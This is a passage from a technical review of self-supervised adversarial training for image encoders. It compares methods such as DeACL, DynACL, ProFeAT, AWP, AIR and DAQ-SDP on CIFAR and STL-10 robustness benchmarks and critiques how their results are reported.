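| | ACL and DynACL | DeACL | ProFeAT | Diverse augmented queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | another view | fixed teacher | fixed teacher | fixed teacher |
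| Sets of normalisation layers | two | one | one | one or four |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-34 |
| Strong distortions | heavy crops, colour | heavy crops, colour, blur, solarisation | AutoAugment | TrivialAugment |
| Weak images also in training | later in the run | only in mixed tests | for the teacher | for the student |
| Effect on robust accuracy | lower | much lower | higher | higher |

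A fixed teacher is not enough to make strong distortions useful, because DeACL has one and did worst. A one-stage encoder depends on strong distortions to learn its features, so it has to accept some harm from them, though a schedule limits the damage. A student with a fixed teacher can learn without them, so they are worth using only if they add useful variety.

Normalisation isn't the main cause of the disagreement either. In Zhang, Tang and Cao's experiments, separate normalisation layers added about half a point, and strong distortions helped without them. Strong distortions also helped ProFeAT, which appears to use a single set of normalisation layers.

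Network size is a more plausible cause. Both negative results come from a ResNet-18 and both positive ones from larger networks. When Zhang, Tang and Cao added a strongly distorted view to a ResNet-18's training, its clean accuracy on the training images fell by 1.7 points, and their method helped this network less than larger ones. Addepalli and colleagues similarly argue that larger networks need more varied data. But the 1.7-point drop is tiny compared with the 32 points that DeACL's student lost on clean test images, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to have caused all of that collapse.

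The kind of distortion probably matters at least as much as its strength. SimCLR's crops can remove 90% of an image, including the object the classifier has to recognise. AutoAugment and TrivialAugment mostly rotate, shift or recolour the image and leave the object in view, so the student can still learn something about the object's class. Papers use both "weak" and "strong" inconsistently. DeACL's weak crop shifts the image by a few pixels, whereas Zhang, Tang and Cao's basic crop is a random resized crop, which Luo and colleagues count as a strong distortion.

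Comparing DeACL with ProFeAT rules out the most explanations, because Addepalli and colleagues also tested AutoAugment on plain DeACL. The two DeACL experiments used the same loss and type of teacher, but strong distortions raised robust accuracy in one and nearly eliminated it in the other. The remaining differences include the distortions, the network and the dataset. Training a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet on the same dataset, each with SimCLR's distortions and with AutoAugment, would separate the effects of network size and distortion type.

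## Regularising weights and features, and adding cluster labels

Zhang, Tang and Cao attribute the robust generalisation gap to too little regularisation as well as too little variety in the images. Their method therefore uses more varied images and makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Other methods constrain the features, or train the encoder using clusters of similar images in place of classes.

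### Why flat minima may generalise

Training moves a network's weights towards a minimum of the loss, which is called sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if it rises slowly. The usual intuition is that the loss curve for new images has much the same shape as the curve for training images but is shifted slightly. Suppose the loss rises by $50u^2$ when one weight moves a distance $u$ from the minimum, and the minimum for new images is 0.1 away from the training minimum. At the training minimum, the loss on new images is then 0.5 above its lowest value. If both curves rise by only $5u^2$, the excess is 0.05.

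In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) looked for this relationship in supervised adversarial training. They shifted a trained network's weights along a random direction and measured the adversarial loss at each point, using new PGD attacks on the shifted network. Earlier studies had found no clear connection with generalisation, but they had reused attacks designed for the unshifted network, which underestimate the loss.

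With new attacks, flatter losses clearly went with smaller robust generalisation gaps. In PGD training of a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then became sharper as the gap widened. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. TRADES, robust self-training and early stopping all gave flatter losses and smaller gaps than plain training run to the end.

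A flat loss isn't enough to make a network robust, though. Early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest robust generalisation gap but not the highest robust test accuracy, because the network's robust accuracy on its training images was only about 60% when training stopped.

### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, flattens the loss directly. It attacks the weights as well as the images and trains the network to keep its loss low under both attacks. With $w_l$ for the weights of layer $l$ and $v_l$ for their perturbation, it solves

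$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(w+v,\,x_i',\,y_i\big).$$

Each update works like this:

1. Run PGD on every image in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights.
3. Shift each layer's weights in the direction that raises this loss, by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's size.
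4. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights.
5. Undo the shift and update the original weights with that gradient.

A weight shift affects every image in the batch, unlike an image attack, which changes one image at a time. The limit on the shift is relative because layers differ in size, and because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can leave the network's output unchanged. One step of weight perturbation is enough in practice and adds about 8% to training time.

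For example, one set of weights might have a training loss of 0.30 that the worst permitted shift raises to 0.80, while another has a loss of 0.35 that rises to only 0.40. The first set is better by the objective of ordinary adversarial training, but the second is better by AWP's, which measures the loss after the shift.

Wu and colleagues justify the method with a generalisation bound. Let $\rho(w)$ be the share of training images that the network gets wrong under attack, and let $u$ be random noise added to the weights. With high probability,

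$$\mathbb E_u\big[\text{robust test error at } w+u\big]\ \le\ \rho(w)+\Big(\mathbb E_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\Big)+C_n ,$$

where $C_n$ doesn't depend on the weights if the noise scales with their size. The term in brackets measures how sharp the loss is on average. AWP lowers the worst case, which is always at least as high as the average.

This explains less than it seems to. In their own experiments, random noise noticeably raised the loss of a plainly trained network only when it was about as large as the weights themselves. For smaller noise the bracketed term is therefore close to zero, and it can't account for a gap of 41 points. Training with random weight noise also barely improved robustness, while adversarial shifts of 0.5% did. The case for AWP rests mostly on its results:

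| Dataset | Training | Best robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at the end (%) | Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
| | PGD with AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 27.22 | 20.82 | 56.33 |
| | PGD with AWP | 30.71 | 30.28 | 54.19 |
| SVHN | PGD | 53.36 | 44.49 | 92.18 |
| | PGD with AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 93.85 |

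Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, AWP raised the best robust accuracy by 2.6 to 5.8 points. It nearly eliminated robust overfitting on the two CIFAR datasets, though it lowered clean accuracy on them by two to four points. Weight penalties, cutout and mixup did no better than early stopping in the same set-up. The gains from AWP also held under AutoAttack, where it raised the accuracy of a WideResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 53.08% to 56.17%. It added only half a point to robust self-training with 500,000 extra images, which suggests that AWP has less to correct when data is plentiful.

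With the size of the shift set to $\gamma=0.02$, the loss was flattest and the gap smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise argues that always using the worst-case shift can undermine robustness, and proposes a criterion for limiting it.

### Weight perturbation without labels

AWP raises a classification loss, so it needs labels. Zhang, Tang and Cao replace that loss with DeACL's, which compares the student's features with the teacher's. They combine this with their varied distortions and call the method DAQ-SDP, for diverse augmented queries and self-supervised double perturbation. "Double" refers to attacking both images and weights.

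With $x_w$ for a weakly distorted image and $\delta$ for the attack on it, the weight perturbation is

$$v^*=\arg\max_{v}\ \Big[d\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_w),\,t(x_w)\big)+\lambda\,d\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_w+\delta),\,f_{\theta+v}(x_w)\big)\Big],$$

with $\lambda=2$ and a size limit of 0.002. The perturbed weights make the student imitate the teacher less well and make its features move further under attack. The student then computes its loss with these weights on all four kinds of input: weakly and strongly distorted images, each with and without an attack. The strongly distorted images thus have no say in the direction of the shift, but the student still has to handle them after it.

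The limit is smaller than in the supervised experiments, which mostly used 0.005 or 0.01. Weight perturbation also starts only after 60 epochs, in a run that normally lasts about 100. Zhang, Tang and Cao argue that true labels help a supervised network to converge even when the task becomes harder. A self-supervised student learns only from the teacher's features, and perturbing its weights early in training could interfere with learning the clean features.

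The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. They report that CIFAR-10 accuracy falls by 0.7 points on clean images and 0.8 under PGD without their "weight self-perturbation scheme", but "without" could mean starting the perturbation from the first epoch or leaving it out altogether. A late start might also do no harm because, in supervised training, the loss stays flat and the gap small until the first cut in the learning rate, so early perturbation has little to correct. Nobody has shown that a two-stage student follows the same pattern.

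The ablation on CIFAR-100 used a ResNet-34, linear probing and 20-step PGD:

| Student's training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeACL's loss | 51.44 | 30.68 |
| With varied distortions | 52.67 | 32.11 |
| With weight perturbation | 51.56 | 32.37 |
| With both (DAQ-SDP) | 53.54 | 33.09 |

Weight perturbation alone added 1.7 points of robust accuracy and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. In supervised training on the same dataset, AWP added twice as much robustness but lowered clean accuracy by two points. The smaller weight shift may explain both differences. The robustness gains from the two parts of DAQ-SDP partly overlap, since they add up to 3.1 points separately but the combined gain is 2.4.

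Zhang, Tang and Cao also measured the flatness of the classification loss after attaching a classifier. It was flatter than the baseline's, but the effect was much weaker than in supervised AWP. One likely reason is that the weight shift that most reduces the similarity may not change the predicted class, so training may do little to protect against shifts that do. The same mismatch weakens label-free image attacks.

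### What happened to the gap

Zhang, Tang and Cao measured training and test accuracy again with the full method. The last column of the table is the robust gap minus the clean gap, which is how much the attack adds to the gap.

| Dataset | Method | Robust: train (%) | Robust: test (%) | Robust gap | Clean gap | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | DeACL's loss | 52.98 | 30.68 | 22.30 | 8.83 | 13.47 |
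| | DAQ-SDP | 50.63 | 33.08 | 17.55 | 5.72 | 11.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeACL's loss | 75.59 | 56.55 | 19.04 | 5.80 | 13.24 |
| | DAQ-SDP | 75.27 | 58.50 | 16.77 | 4.41 | 12.36 |

The gap shrank by 4.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, about half of the reduction came from lower robust accuracy on the training images, which doesn't help anyone using the encoder. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of it came from higher accuracy on test images.

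More than 60% of the reduction on each dataset came from a smaller clean gap, so DAQ-SDP mainly helps the encoder generalise better on clean data. The part of the gap specific to attacks fell by only 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. These measurements are for the full method, so they don't separate the effects of weight perturbation and the distortions.

### Making features independent of style

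Regularisation can also apply to features. In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat every image as a combination of content and style. In a photograph of a dog, the dog is content, while the colour cast and framing are style. They assume that the two are independent, that only content determines the class, and that random distortions change only style. If so, the encoder's behaviour shouldn't depend on which distortion the program applies.

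An earlier method, standard invariant regularisation, enforces this for unattacked images. Adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR) extends it to attacked ones. For each image $x$, let $x^u$ be a copy with distortion $u$ and $\tilde x^u$ its attacked version. Let $f$ be the encoder with its projector, $t$ a temperature and $B$ the batch. AIR computes two quantities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_u(x)&=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(\tilde x^u))/t\big)}{\sum_{x_k\in B}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_k),f(\tilde x_k^u))/t\big)},\\
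b_u(x)&=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde x^u),f(x^u))/t\big)}{\sum_{x_k\in B}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde x_k^u),f(x_k^u))/t\big)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The quantity $a_u$ is high if the attacked copy stays close to the original image, compared with how close other images' attacked copies stay to theirs. The quantity $b_u$ does the same for the attacked copy and the distorted copy from which the attack started. AIR multiplies the two and compares the products under two distortions, $i$ and $j$:

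$$\mathcal L_{\text{AIR}}=\sum_{x\in B}a_i(x)\,b_i(x)\,\log\frac{a_i(x)\,b_i(x)}{a_j(x)\,b_j(x)} .$$

The products don't sum to 1 over the batch, so this quantity isn't strictly a Kullback–Leibler divergence, although Xu and colleagues call it one. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

AIR only penalises distortions that change how the images in a batch compare with one another, so the contrastive loss has to deal with damage that affects all of them equally. For example, a batch has two images and the temperature is 0.5. Under distortion $i$, both attacked copies have a similarity of 0.8 to their originals, so $a_i$ is 0.5 for each. Under distortion $j$, the similarity is 0.4 for one image and 0.8 for the other, so $a_j$ is 0.31 and 0.69. If every $b$ is 0.5, the penalty is about 0.04. But if distortion $j$ lowers both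 similarities to 0.4, $a_j$ is again 0.5 for each image and the penalty is zero, even though the attack does more damage.

The full objective is the ACL or DynACL loss plus the standard and adversarial regularisers, each weighted by 0.5. The table shows linear probing results for a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Method | AutoAttack (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ACL | 37.39 | 78.27 |
| | ACL with AIR | 38.89 | 80.03 |
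| | DynACL | 45.05 | 75.39 |
| | DynACL with AIR | 45.17 | 78.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACL | 15.78 | 45.70 |
| | ACL with AIR | 16.14 | 49.75 |
| | DynACL | 19.31 | 45.67 |
| | DynACL with AIR | 20.45 | 46.84 |
| STL-10 | ACL | 35.80 | 67.90 |
| | ACL with AIR | 36.94 | 68.91 |
| | DynACL | 46.49 | 69.59 |
| | DynACL with AIR | 47.66 | 72.30 |

Every figure improves, but robust accuracy rises by at most 1.5 points, usually less than clean accuracy does. The 2.7-point gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be overstated, because Luo and colleagues measured 77.41% for DynACL, which would reduce AIR's gain to 0.7 points. Xu and colleagues give error margins of about 0.1 points, but these come from repeating the fine-tuning of a single pretrained encoder, and a second pretraining run might differ by more.

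The regulariser's benefit comes mostly from its adversarial part. For ACL on CIFAR-10, the adversarial part alone raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points, and the standard part alone raised it by 0.1. After adversarial full fine-tuning, the two parts together added 0.4 points to ACL and 0.1 to DynACL.

Xu and colleagues also tested the encoders on images with 15 kinds of everyday corruption, such as noise and blur, where independence from style should help most. With ACL on CIFAR-10, AIR raised accuracy by 2.0 points under mild corruption and 1.5 under severe, about as much as on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the gain fell from 4.7 points under mild corruption to 1.9 under severe. AIR therefore made the encoder more accurate in general, with little sign of extra resistance to changes in style.

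The weakest of the assumptions is that distortions change only style, because ACL's harsh crops can remove the object altogether.

### Consistent predictions in supervised training

Consistency regularisation, a close relative of AIR used in supervised training, penalises a classifier when it gives different predictions for differently distorted and attacked copies of one image. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, one such method, Cons-AT, improves slightly on standard PGD training, by roughly as much as AIR improves on ACL.

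Consistency is safer to enforce with labels, because a classifier that gave every image the same prediction would satisfy the penalty but increase its main loss. AIR has no predictions to compare, so, like other label-free methods, it also penalises harmless changes in the features.

### Removing false negatives

The contrastive loss also pushes apart images of the same class, because it treats every other image in the batch as a negative. Negatives from the same class are called false negatives. With 512 images per batch, each view has 1,022 negatives, of which about 102 are false negatives on CIFAR-10 and about 10 on CIFAR-100.

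Suppose a view of a cat has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, 0.1 to a truck and 0.7 to another cat. At a temperature of 0.5 the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8}+e^{0.2}+e^{1.4}}\approx 0.63 .$$

Most of this comes from the other cat, and without that cat the loss would be 0.18. Much of the training therefore goes into separating two cats. An attack will also tend to push the view towards the other cat, which doesn't cross a class boundary.

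Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, identify false negatives as the major reason why contrastive encoders are easier to attack than supervised ones. They compared SimCLR with a supervised contrastive loss that uses labels to avoid false negatives. Clean accuracy was 92.7% for SimCLR and 95.5% for the supervised version. Across four attacks, accuracy ranged from 4.3% to 26.8% for SimCLR and from 11.5% to 38.8% for the supervised version. The supervised loss also pulls images of the same class together, so the difference isn't due to false negatives alone.

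Without labels, false negatives have to be guessed. One existing method drops every negative whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the other cat and keep the truck. Gupta and colleagues add an adaptive version of this method to adversarial training. Across their attacks, the median gain was 5.5% over RoCL and 4.4% over ACL, apparently in relative terms. If so, an ACL encoder with 37.6% robust accuracy would improve by about 1.7 points, assuming the same gain under AutoAttack.

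Highly similar images don't always belong to the same class. A dog that looks like a cat may also exceed the threshold, even though the encoder needs such negatives to learn the boundary between the two classes. The guesses are also less reliable when the features they depend on are poor.

*Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning* (2021) uses pseudo-labels to find false negatives in non-adversarial contrastive learning. On ImageNet, removing them closed 51.7% of the gap between SimCLR and the supervised contrastive loss. The gap was larger on datasets with more classes, even though false negatives are rarer there. The paper concludes that false negatives do more harm on such datasets, but the gap may instead be larger because labels are more useful when there are more classes to tell apart.

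DeACL's student gains nothing directly from this repair, since its loss has no negatives.

### Cluster labels after pretraining

Removing false negatives only stops the loss from separating images of the same class. Cluster labels go further by training the encoder to group images. AdvCL uses them throughout pretraining, whereas Luo and colleagues add them in a short phase at the end, which turns DynACL into DynACL++:

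1. Pass every training image through the encoder with the clean stream's normalisation layers, and group the feature vectors with k-means. Each image's cluster number becomes its label.
2. Switch to the attacked stream's layers, freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on clean images with these labels for 10 epochs.
3. Unfreeze the encoder and train it together with the classifier for 25 epochs, using the TRADES loss and the same labels.
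4. Discard the classifier and keep the encoder.

The clean stream supplies the clusters because its features are more accurate on unattacked images. The linear classifier trains first because it starts with random weights. If the encoder trained with it from the start, the first updates could distort features that took 1,000 epochs to learn, which is a risk in fine-tuning generally.

Luo and colleagues tested the extra phase with and without the schedule that weakens the distortions. The results are for CIFAR-10 with linear probing of a ResNet-18.

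| Weakening distortions | Cluster-label phase | AutoAttack (%) | PGD (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no (ACL) | 37.62 | 40.44 | 79.32 |
| no | yes | 43.24 | 45.48 | 77.40 |
| yes | no (DynACL) | 45.04 | 48.40 | 77.41 |
| yes | yes (DynACL++) | 46.46 | 49.21 | 79.81 |

The cluster-label phase alone recovers 5.6 of the 8.6 points that separate ACL from supervised adversarial training, and it adds less than an hour to DynACL's training.

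After DynACL, the phase mostly improves clean accuracy. It adds 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy rises by only 0.8 points. This may be because DynACL's mild distortions late in training do too little to group images by class, and training on clusters restores that grouping.

AdvCL gained much less from cluster labels than DynACL++ did. When its clusters came from a network trained only on CIFAR-10, it was no more robust than ACL. Poor clusters probably don't explain this, since that network reached 88.15% clean accuracy under linear probing. The difference may come from how the two methods use the labels. AdvCL trains on the cluster labels and a contrastive loss together, so the two objectives compete until the end of training. DynACL++ drops the contrastive loss for its last 25 epochs and trains only to predict the cluster labels robustly, which is much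 closer to the final test.

Cluster labels don't replace true labels, and they don't improve robustness once true labels are available. After adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, DynACL++, which adds cluster labels to DynACL, scored 50.31% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.54% for DynACL.

Xu and colleagues added the same phase to DynACL with AIR. AutoAttack accuracy reached 46.99% on CIFAR-10 and 20.61% on CIFAR-100, about half a point above DynACL++ on each, and clean accuracy was nearly two points higher. They took the DynACL++ figures from Luo and colleagues' paper, so differences between the two teams' experiments may explain part of the half-point gain.

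## Whether the gains survive other attacks, networks and datasets

Most papers on self-supervised adversarial training report that their new method performs best, but results are hard to compare across papers because the teams use different networks, teachers and classifier settings. Zhang, Tang and Cao provide one of the few direct comparisons of recent methods, using linear probing of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.

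| Method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | PGD minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynACL with AIR | 79.79 | 51.07 | 47.61 | 3.46 |
| TARO | 84.23 | 53.36 | 45.68 | 7.68 |
| DeACL | 82.46 | 56.86 | 47.99 | 8.87 |
| DAQ-SDP | 84.57 | 58.57 | 49.22 | 9.35 |

DynACL is the only one-stage method here. When Zhang, Tang and Cao added the TARO attack to DeACL, clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.3 points.

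DAQ-SDP comes first in all three accuracy columns, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the attack. It is 7.5 points more robust than DynACL with AIR under PGD but only 1.6 points more robust under AutoAttack. DeACL's lead over DynACL with AIR shrinks from 5.8 points under PGD to 0.4 under AutoAttack, and TARO goes from 2.3 points ahead to 1.9 behind.

### What a nine-point difference between attacks means

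For 935 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, AutoAttack found a perturbation that fools the DAQ-SDP encoder and its classifier, but 20-step PGD did not. The PGD score therefore wrongly counts these images as robust.

Some difference is normal because AutoAttack is stronger. For supervised TRADES, it is 1.8 points on a ResNet-18 and 2.7 on a WideResNet. The gap between a weaker and a stronger attack can be much larger for encoders that never trained against attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, an ordinary SimCLR encoder looked fairly robust on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack, with 37.86% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 0.03% under a PGD attack.

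Addepalli and colleagues use the difference between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy to check for gradient masking, in which an irregular loss surface makes weak attacks fail. They advise against ranking defences by PGD accuracy. Their measurements suggest that the masking in DeACL is partial. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet, DeACL scored 32.66% under PGD, 24.66% under GAMA and 23.82% under AutoAttack. GAMA also follows gradients, but with a different loss, and it accounts for eight of the nearly nine points between PGD and AutoAttack. The gradients therefore still lead to most of the perturbations that PGD missed. Separate scores for the four attacks in AutoAttack would help to confirm whether the masking is partial, because one of them, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

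Neither training without labels nor the two-stage design can be the whole cause. DynACL also trains without labels, and its difference is small. ProFeAT also has a teacher and a student, and its difference on CIFAR-10 is only about 2.5 points on both networks. ProFeAT differs from DeACL in its projector, attack, distortions and smoothness weight, and any of these might be responsible.

### Whether the smaller gap would hold under AutoAttack

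The published robust generalisation gaps, 19.0 points for DeACL's loss on CIFAR-10 and 16.8 for DAQ-SDP, were measured with PGD. Zhang, Tang and Cao give AutoAttack results only for test images, so readers can't calculate the gaps under AutoAttack. But the test results do limit what those gaps could be.

Let $\Delta$ be the change in AutoAttack accuracy on the training images when DAQ-SDP replaces DeACL's loss. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy on the test images rose by 1.23 points, so the gap changed by

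$$\Delta-1.23 .$$

The gap shrank unless training accuracy rose by more than 1.23 points, and under PGD training accuracy fell by 0.32 points. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is 2.11 points, and training accuracy under PGD fell by 2.35. Results under the two attacks would have to differ quite a lot for the gap to have grown, so it probably did shrink, though by how much is unknown.

### Other networks and teachers

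Zhang, Tang and Cao repeated the comparison with smaller and larger networks and with teachers trained by SimSiam and BYOL. The table shows what DAQ-SDP adds to DeACL in each setting. The last column, AutoAttack accuracy divided by clean accuracy, is the share of correctly classified clean images that are still classified correctly under AutoAttack.

| Setting | Clean gain | PGD gain | AutoAttack: DeACL → DAQ-SDP (%) | AutoAttack gain | Share surviving (%) |
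|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, SimCLR | +1.59 | +1.20 | 45.31 → 45.12 | −0.19 | 56.5 → 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34, SimCLR | +2.11 | +1.71 | 47.99 → 49.22 | +1.23 | 58.2 → 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, SimCLR | +1.90 | +2.35 | 48.24 → 49.49 | +1.25 | 57.9 → 58.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34, SimSiam | +2.02 | +1.36 | 47.20 → 47.69 | +0.49 | 60.2 → 59.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34, BYOL | +2.76 | +1.31 | 47.67 → 49.07 | +1.40 | 57.3 → 57.1 |
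| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, SimCLR | +2.10 | +2.41 | 21.31 → 23.42 | +2.11 | 41.4 → 43.7 |

Zhang, Tang and Cao write that their method improves on DeACL across model sizes. That is correct for clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, but the ResNet-18 shows no gain under AutoAttack.

Robust accuracy varied by up to 0.35 points in either direction across DAQ-SDP's five runs, so two single runs could differ by 0.7 points by chance. The gains of 1.2 points or more exceed that difference. The gain of 0.49 points with a SimSiam teacher is within it, although an average of five runs varies less than a single run. The loss of 0.19 points on the ResNet-18 is best read as no change.

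On CIFAR-10, DAQ-SDP's encoder classifies more images correctly, but the share of its correctly classified images that survive AutoAttack stays about the same or falls slightly. This fits the earlier finding that most of the narrowing of the gap came from clean accuracy. The result is a little less disappointing than it looks, because the additional correct images are probably difficult ones near the decision boundary, where an attack should succeed more easily. The share clearly rises only on CIFAR-100.

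The DeACL figures in the ResNet-18 row also look copied from the paper Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, because clean accuracy and the results for both attacks are identical. DeACL and DAQ-SDP may therefore have had different teachers. With the teacher that Addepalli and colleagues trained, DeACL scored 48.15% on a ResNet-18, three points above DAQ-SDP and slightly above the table's DeACL result for a ResNet-34. The better-trained teacher raised DeACL's score at least as much as doubling the network's size did, and more than all of DAQ-SDP's additions did on CIFAR-10.

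The variation between repeated runs in one laboratory is a poor estimate of how much a result would change in another. Addepalli and colleagues' three runs of DeACL had a standard deviation of only 0.05 points under AutoAttack, but their average was 2.8 points higher than the published score.

ProFeAT's lead over DeACL also depends on the network. These results are for linear probing on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

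| Network | Weights (millions) | DeACL (%) | ProFeAT (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.3 | 21.91 | 22.61 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 23.00 | 25.86 | 2.86 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.3 | 23.82 | 26.81 | 2.99 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.8 | 17.49 | 21.52 | 4.03 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another instead of using convolutions. It is the largest network and the least robust, but has the highest clean accuracy (61.34% with DeACL and 65.08% with ProFeAT). Its teacher was trained on ImageNet, so both the architecture and the training data change in this row.

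One-stage training seems to gain little from a larger network. Addepalli and colleagues ran the official DynACL++ code on the WideResNet and got 45.50% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a point below the published ResNet-18 result. This may be because settings chosen for a ResNet-18 don't suit a network four times as large.

ProFeAT loses less robust accuracy than supervised TRADES when training uses fewer attack steps. With two PGD steps per update instead of five, ProFeAT's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 26.89% to 26.23%, while that of TRADES fell from 25.77% to 23.99%.

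### Linear probing against full fine-tuning

All the results so far come from linear probing. Luo and colleagues tested the same encoders in three ways, each time using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacking it with AutoAttack.

| Pretraining | Linear probing (%) | Adversarial linear probing (%) | Adversarial full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 |
| AdvCL, clusters from CIFAR-10 | 37.46 | 37.28 | 48.58 |
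| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 |
| AdvCL, clusters from ImageNet network | 42.57 | 42.54 | 49.97 |
| DynACL | 45.04 | 45.72 | 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 47.95 | 50.31 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 |

Under linear probing, the best self-supervised encoder beats the worst by more than 20 points. Full fine-tuning, here 25 epochs of TRADES with 50,000 true labels, narrows the gap to 5.5 points, or 2.0 without RoCL. After fine-tuning, all the self-supervised starting points except RoCL and the version of AdvCL without ImageNet beat the supervised one, by half a point to 1.6 points.

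Training the linear layer on attacked images makes less difference. It added 3.3 points to ACL and almost nothing to AdvCL. DynACL gained 0.7 points of robust accuracy but lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy.

Addepalli and colleagues argue for linear probing as the main test. Full fine-tuning changes the network so much, they say, that the result may depend on the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight between accuracy and robustness as well as on the pretraining. If the question is which method learns more robust features, they are right. It is less obvious that this is what a user cares about. Somebody who has 50,000 labels will fine-tune with them, and most of the differences between methods that fill these papers will then disappear. (The fine-tuning has to be adversarial. Addepalli and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of a robust network on clean images left it with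 0% robust accuracy.)

Linear probing also favours features that a linear layer can easily separate. Addepalli and colleagues tried two other classifiers, a small two-layer network and k-nearest neighbours, on the frozen WideResNet encoders. The k-nearest neighbours method classifies each image by a vote among the ten most similar training images. The table gives clean accuracy.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10: DeACL (%) | CIFAR-10: ProFeAT (%) | CIFAR-100: DeACL (%) | CIFAR-100: ProFeAT (%) |
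|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 83.60 | 87.44 | 52.90 | 61.05 |
| Two layers | 85.66 | 89.37 | 55.05 | 63.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.00 | 87.38 | 56.82 | 58.09 |

With a linear classifier, ProFeAT leads DeACL by eight points on CIFAR-100. That lead drops to 1.3 points when each image is classified by the labels of the most similar images, and on CIFAR-10 it almost vanishes. DeACL's features evidently group the classes better than its accuracy with a linear classifier suggests. But ProFeAT keeps its full lead with the two-layer classifier, so its advantage doesn't come only from using a linear one.

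With a two-layer classifier, ProFeAT's robust accuracy under GAMA was 1.3 points higher than DeACL's on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points higher on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.6 and 2.8 points for linear probing. The nearest-neighbour robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, 54.58% and 55.77%, are probably inflated because the attack targeted a linear classifier instead of the nearest-neighbour vote.

"Linear probing" refers to different procedures in different papers. Luo and colleagues trained the linear layer on CIFAR-10 with a starting learning rate of 0.01 and reported results from the last epoch. Zhang, Tang and Cao started at 0.1. Addepalli and colleagues chose among rates from 0.05 to 5 and used 1,000 held-out training images to pick the best epoch. It's unclear how much these choices contribute to the disagreements between papers, but they are another reason not to give much weight to a difference of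 half a point.

### Training on other datasets

Luo and colleagues described DynACL++ as the first self-supervised method to outperform its supervised counterpart. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, DynACL++ scored 46.46% and the supervised counterpart 46.23%, a difference of about 20 test images. A supervised TRADES encoder that Addepalli and colleagues trained on the same type of network scored higher than both, at 47.60%.

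On CIFAR-100, DynACL++ was 3.2 points less robust than supervised training (20.05% against 23.27%), but on STL-10 it was 18 points more robust (47.21% against 29.21%) and over 21 points more accurate on clean images. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images but 100,000 unlabelled ones, which probably explains most of the difference. Of the three datasets, only STL-10 resembles the situation these methods are meant for, with few labels and many images.

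The ranking of the self-supervised methods also changes with the dataset. AdvCL with cluster labels from the training images themselves was no more robust than ACL on CIFAR-10, but beat it by 12 points on STL-10 (45.26% against 33.24%).

### Transfer to images the encoder never saw

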